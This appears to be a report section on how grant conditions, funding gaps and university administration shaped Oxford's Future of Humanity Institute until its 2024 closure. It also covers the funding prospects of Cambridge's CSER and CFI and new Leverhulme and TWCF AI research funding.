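Grant money at FHI often didn't pay for work the researchers thought worth doing, although the estimates of governance research assume that every pound did. FHI's academic grants came with a set subject and an end date, and its money passed through a university faculty that eventually stopped FHI from hiring. The Cambridge centres have outlived FHI, but TWCF's second grant to CSER ended in November 2022, and the ten-year term of CFI's Leverhulme grant ran out around October 2026.

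### Research done to satisfy a grant

Sandberg quotes an online comment by a member of FHI, who blamed its less relevant early work on having to "chase academic funding pots" because it lacked private money. The commenter thought the problem could get worse, since private donors might be put off by these papers, leaving FHI even more dependent on grants.

From November 2005 to July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books. For a research staff of four, that is nearly six journal papers per person per year, although unpaid associates may have written some of them. Sandberg accepts that a fair amount of this work may have been done to fulfil grants. A publication record that is impressive by academic standards can therefore hide a good deal of work that a centre's own staff would rather have skipped.

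By 2014 some researchers had much more freedom than others. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that Bostrom and Dewey could spend almost all their time on what they thought most important. The others largely could too, but under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". A private donor funded Dewey, but the Martin School probably paid Bostrom's salary. A conventional funder could therefore leave a researcher about as free as a private donor did, if it defined the project loosely enough.

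FHI never estimated how much time it lost. If the other seven researchers each spent a quarter of the year on work they would have preferred to drop, that time would have cost about £135,000 at £77,000 per researcher, or nearly a fifth of the institute's annual budget. The quarter is only a guess.

### Gaps between grants

There is usually a gap between the end of one fixed-term grant and the start of the next. In 2014 FHI had recently used its reserves to keep two researchers whose grants had run out, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that it had to cover such gaps quite often. The £100,000 it had left would have paid for the whole institute for about seven weeks. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted another £50,000 just to cover gaps between grants.

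FHI also lost potential staff because funding was slow. About eighteen months before that conversation, it had advertised a post and found four applicants it wanted, but it could pay for only one. It hired a second a year later, and another project hired a third within a couple of months. A grant competition could hardly have helped in time, since the Leverhulme centres competition took a year from opening to result and few good candidates can wait that long for an offer.

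Some useful activities were hard to fund through grants, because a grant for a specific piece of research has little room for them. Ó hÉigeartaigh listed prizes for students who planned dissertations on FHI's subjects, a summer school for very talented young people, free copies of important books, and an educational film. The prizes had cost only a few thousand pounds and had worked well for meeting promising researchers. Such activities bring people into a subject, which matters most when the subject is new and has no university departments to train them.

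FHI's institutional funders asked it not to keep its progress reports online, though anyone could request a copy. This made it a little harder for potential donors to find out what the institute had done with its money.

Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. By that standard, CFI's ten years of funding from the Leverhulme Trust was better than two three-year grants from TWCF would have been, even if the totals had been equal.

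### What outside scrutiny was good for

There is a good case for some of these constraints, because a researcher who can work on anything, for a donor who already agrees, may never have to persuade a sceptic. Many people who built AI systems doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers responded by regularly presenting and publishing at AI conferences. Their papers had to meet the same standards as everyone else's, and Sandberg says this work helped to make technical AI safety a credible field.

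The Martin School, under its director Ian Goldin, expected each institute to answer the question "so what?" by explaining how its research could change anything. If the answer was good, the school would help take the research to policymakers around the world. Sandberg remembers this as support for FHI's ambitions rather than a burden.

The Oxford name was valuable too. In a 2018 poem about the institute, Bostrom wrote that its unusual habits were "shielded from ridicule" in a place where people still wore academic caps and gowns. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh listed making existential risk a legitimate subject among FHI's achievements. A few researchers in a rented office would have found that legitimacy much harder to gain, however good their arguments.

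Peer reviewers are better at judging whether work is sound than whether its question matters. They can find an error in a proof about artificial agents without knowing whether the proof will ever help anyone. The harm at the Future of Humanity Institute came mostly from funders' control of the topic. Funders can let researchers choose their own topics and still use peer review, as the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council do.

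### The freeze at Oxford

After Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, money was no longer FHI's main problem. The institute grew to about 40 staff, and at its fullest, in late 2019, people put desks wherever they would fit. But getting anything through the university was difficult. One administrator jokingly defined a unit of work, "the Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

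In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The Faculty occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, according to Ough, but by June 2022 the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level. The Governance of AI Program left the university in 2021, which Sandberg attributes to the Faculty's restrictions.

The rules also stopped work that someone was willing to pay for. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, had led a project to forecast the first wave of Covid-19. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered the money. But part of the money was for software engineers outside Oxford, and FHI found it too difficult to get the grant through the university, so the larger project never happened.

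In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April.

### Who was at fault?

Every former member of staff who spoke to Ough believed that the freezes and other measures were meant to throttle FHI. Bostrom blamed a difference in culture. He thought the Faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them forty years later, while FHI wanted to hire quickly as its questions changed. Sandberg added that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines, and that the insistence on conventional academic careers sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

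Other insiders put some of the blame on the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its offences were minor ones, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email system, travelling without filling in risk assessments, and once forgetting to cancel a visitor's SIM card, which the Faculty had to keep paying for. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence, and staff told Ough that the university took this badly.

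Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's training scheme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but had set the institute back by about a year.

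In January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996, because he had heard that a critic was about to. In it he had used a racial slur and written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He called the email disgusting and apologised, but some colleagues found the apology insensitive. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist. By Bostrom's account, the university later said that the email had played no part in FHI's closure and that Oxford lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted this. Its only public explanation for the closure is that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research.

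The evidence is lopsided, because the Faculty's chair declined to comment and most of the people who gave accounts worked for FHI. Their admissions are therefore more telling than their complaints. Sandberg admits that FHI invested too little in university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to others, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too big for one. The Faculty could evidently work with a similar institute, since the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied very large questions within the Faculty of Philosophy, outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand. Still, FHI had become larger than the Faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. A small department would have found that hard to manage even if everyone had got on well.

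Most of FHI's money by then came from Open Philanthropy, so conventional funders did not cause any of this. The conditions on their earlier grants may even have helped to hold the institute and the Faculty together. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The two drifted further apart as FHI attracted donors who, unlike academic funders, did not require its researchers to produce papers the Faculty could recognise as good work.

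### What a centre costs its university

The Oxford case also shows a risk of relying on conventional funders, most of which give only to established institutions. FHI's senior staff considered leaving the university, moving into one of its colleges, or transferring to physics. The AI governance team did leave, and could expect its donors to follow. A Leverhulme centre would find leaving much harder, because Leverhulme's competition is for universities.

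Universities also have financial reasons to hesitate before hosting a centre. University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) warns academics that a Leverhulme centre usually loses money for the departments involved. It assumes that the next round will follow earlier rules, under which the Trust pays to replace a centre leader's teaching for up to a third of their time over three years, or one year of full-time work. If a director spends half their time on the centre for ten years, the university has to cover the other four years itself. Academics without a leadership role get no teaching cover.

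In successful bids, universities have also offered extra contributions. Glasgow suggests one free doctoral studentship for every £1 million of grant, or ten for a full-sized centre, and expects its departments to approve a loss of at least 10%. These commitments give a university a strong interest in the centre's success, and a reason not to take on another centre when money is short.

### Did the money last at Cambridge?

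TWCF's second grant to CSER suggests that the foundation was satisfied with the first, but it isn't known to have made a third. The Future of Life Institute then helped to pay for a director from 2023, and Tallinn made a grant in 2024 to the AI programme that CSER shares with CFI. CSER has therefore returned, at least in part, to being funded by donors concerned with AI risk, as it was when it started.

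CFI faces a bigger change, because a single grant gave it up to £1 million a year. Most of its research posts began in spring 2017, so some of the money may last a little beyond October 2026 if the Trust allows it. It is unclear whether the Trust has agreed to any further support.

A simple renewal through the centres competition looks unlikely. According to Bournemouth University's summary for its staff, new centres under the 2024 call should not duplicate existing work on a similar scale. This condition does not directly cover renewals, but a bid to continue CFI's present programme would fit it badly. CFI would also have to win Cambridge's internal contest again.

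The next competition opens in February 2027, with outline proposals due that June. In the last round, the Trust made its decisions in March 2025, nine months after the outline deadline. On a similar timetable, the next decisions would come in about March 2028, roughly seventeen months after CFI's ten years of funding ended.

CFI's researchers can still apply for the Leverhulme Trust's ordinary project grants, but the Trust caps these at £500,000 over five years, or at most £100,000 a year each. CFI would need ten at once to replace the original grant, each with its own topic and round of peer review, and would then face the problems FHI had in 2014.

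Meanwhile, the centre is seeking gifts and partnerships from philanthropists and companies that want AI to be "a force for good", according to the University of Cambridge's page *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Company money could be awkward for a centre whose researchers have written about how outsiders can check AI companies' claims. The page names Imperial and Berkeley as CFI's partners but does not mention Oxford.

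### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

In November 2023, at about the time Oxford was preparing to let FHI's last contracts expire, Cambridge gave its two centres a more permanent home in the new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute also includes a third centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, and does teaching and research, according to the directory entry *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. Cave now co-directs the institute and is also CFI's academic director.

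Teaching can help a centre last much longer, because a university can pay teaching staff partly from students' fees, and their posts don't usually end with a research grant. The Institute for Technology and Humanity has announced six new assistant professors, two at each centre, all of whom would be teaching that academic year. These posts are stronger evidence that Cambridge means to keep the centres than another short grant would be.

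Most of the six work on AI in some way, but few of them on how to govern it:

- At CSER, Alexandru Marcoci studies global risk with a focus on AI, and Charlotte Hammer studies infectious disease.
- At CFI, Lucius Caviola studies the social science of AI, and Dorian Peters works on ethical design.
- At the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, Umang Bhatt works on trustworthy AI, and Ariel Goldstein studies human and machine cognition.

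The post closest to governance is also at CFI. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page lists Christoph Winter as its assistant professor of law and AI. It also lists a CFI fellow funded by UKRI, so the centre has received at least some public money in addition to the Leverhulme Trust's.

Lecturers in these posts have less time for research than postdoctoral researchers with no students. A department also has to appoint people who can teach its courses, which may favour recognised subjects over unusual ones. But CSER has grown since 2014, when it had one shared employee, and is now part of an institute with its own professors and students. The Leverhulme and TWCF grants probably contributed a good deal to this growth, because they kept the centres going long enough for Cambridge to decide that it wanted them.

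This work continued at Oxford on a smaller scale after FHI closed. Ough reports that Toby Ord, one of FHI's best-known researchers, went on to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. The school could take him on because it still has Martin's endowment.

### The Leverhulme Trust's second AI centre

The Trust funded AI research again in 2025, through a new centre at Durham rather than more money for Cambridge. Durham University's *Durham to launch Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life* (2025) says the centre will study how people live with algorithms and how algorithms affect what people think and do. Its director is Louise Amoore, a political geographer who has written about the ethics of machine learning and the use of algorithms in border security. It has partners in York, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and North Carolina.

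Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025) gives the grant as £10 million over ten years, the same as CFI's maximum. The questions are quite different. The directory entry *Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, Durham University* lists four research programmes:

- Generativity
- Image and Language
- Synthetic Worlds
- Being Human

Four smaller groups study decisions, data, publics and forms of life. The group on decisions looks at how choices change when people and algorithms make them together, which could help someone designing rules for AI. But the centre's examples are things like ChatGPT, social media and public health, and its plans hardly cover machines at or above human level. Its work counts as research on AI's effects on society, with some relevance to governance and very little to existential risk.

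The Trust's rules for that round help explain the difference. The Trust left the topic open but wanted bids led by the arts, humanities and social sciences. A centre for technical AI safety research would have struggled to qualify, but a philosopher or lawyer could have led a bid about the long-term future of AI. Either no such bid reached the final stage or the trustees preferred others.

Anna Vignoles, the Trust's director, put its spending at £100 million for the first ten centres and £30 million for the three chosen in 2025, in a statement carried by the University of Edinburgh. CFI and Durham together account for £20 million of this, or about 15%, which is a lot for one subject in a competition open to almost every discipline. Alan Jope, who became the Trust's chairman in 2024, also seems interested in the subject. He wrote in his foreword to the 2024 annual report that debates about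 living with AI need politics, sociology, economics and law, which are the main disciplines of AI governance.

### The £100 million centenary programme

In July 2025 the Trust marked its hundredth year by promising an extra £100 million for research, on top of the £120 million or so it gives each year. Writing for Wonkhe, Vignoles said the Trust would commit the money over the next few years, at a time when universities were under severe financial pressure. Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* (2025) gives the breakdown:

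| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five new research centres, up to £10 million each | £50 million |
| Training for at least 200 doctoral students | £20 million |
| Leadership awards of up to £1 million each | £20 million |
| Partnerships to support under-represented groups | £10 million |

None of this money is set aside for AI, but researchers working on AI risk or governance could compete for most of it. The new centres will be open to all topics, without the 2024 preference for the arts, humanities and social sciences. Vignoles told Times Higher Education that the Trust would let experts decide what was interesting and then "fight it out in the competition". A leadership award could also suit a researcher who wants to build a small AI governance team. £1 million would pay for thirteen researcher-years at FHI's 2014 costs, but fewer at today's salaries.

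Few reviewers would now dismiss the long-term future of AI as science fiction, which would give a new bid on the subject one advantage over Cambridge's in 2014. But a bidder in 2027 could not present its centre as the first of its kind, as Cambridge could, and would have to show that it was not repeating the work of CFI, CSER, Durham and many others. A narrow proposal, such as one on how to verify an international agreement about training AI systems, might show this more easily than a proposal for another broad centre on AI and society.

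### TWCF after CSER

TWCF has continued to fund work on AI, but in small amounts and for a different purpose. It made grants to Oxford in 2023 and 2026 for research on AI and human flourishing, which is much closer to its founder's interests in character and human nature than extreme technological risk was. These grants also resemble the earlier one to Jesus College.

Research on flourishing can inform governance, because a government that wants AI to benefit people needs some idea of what benefits them. But it doesn't address how to prevent a catastrophe or who should control a very powerful system. Neither TWCF nor the Leverhulme Trust is known to have made a large grant specifically for those questions in 2025 or 2026.
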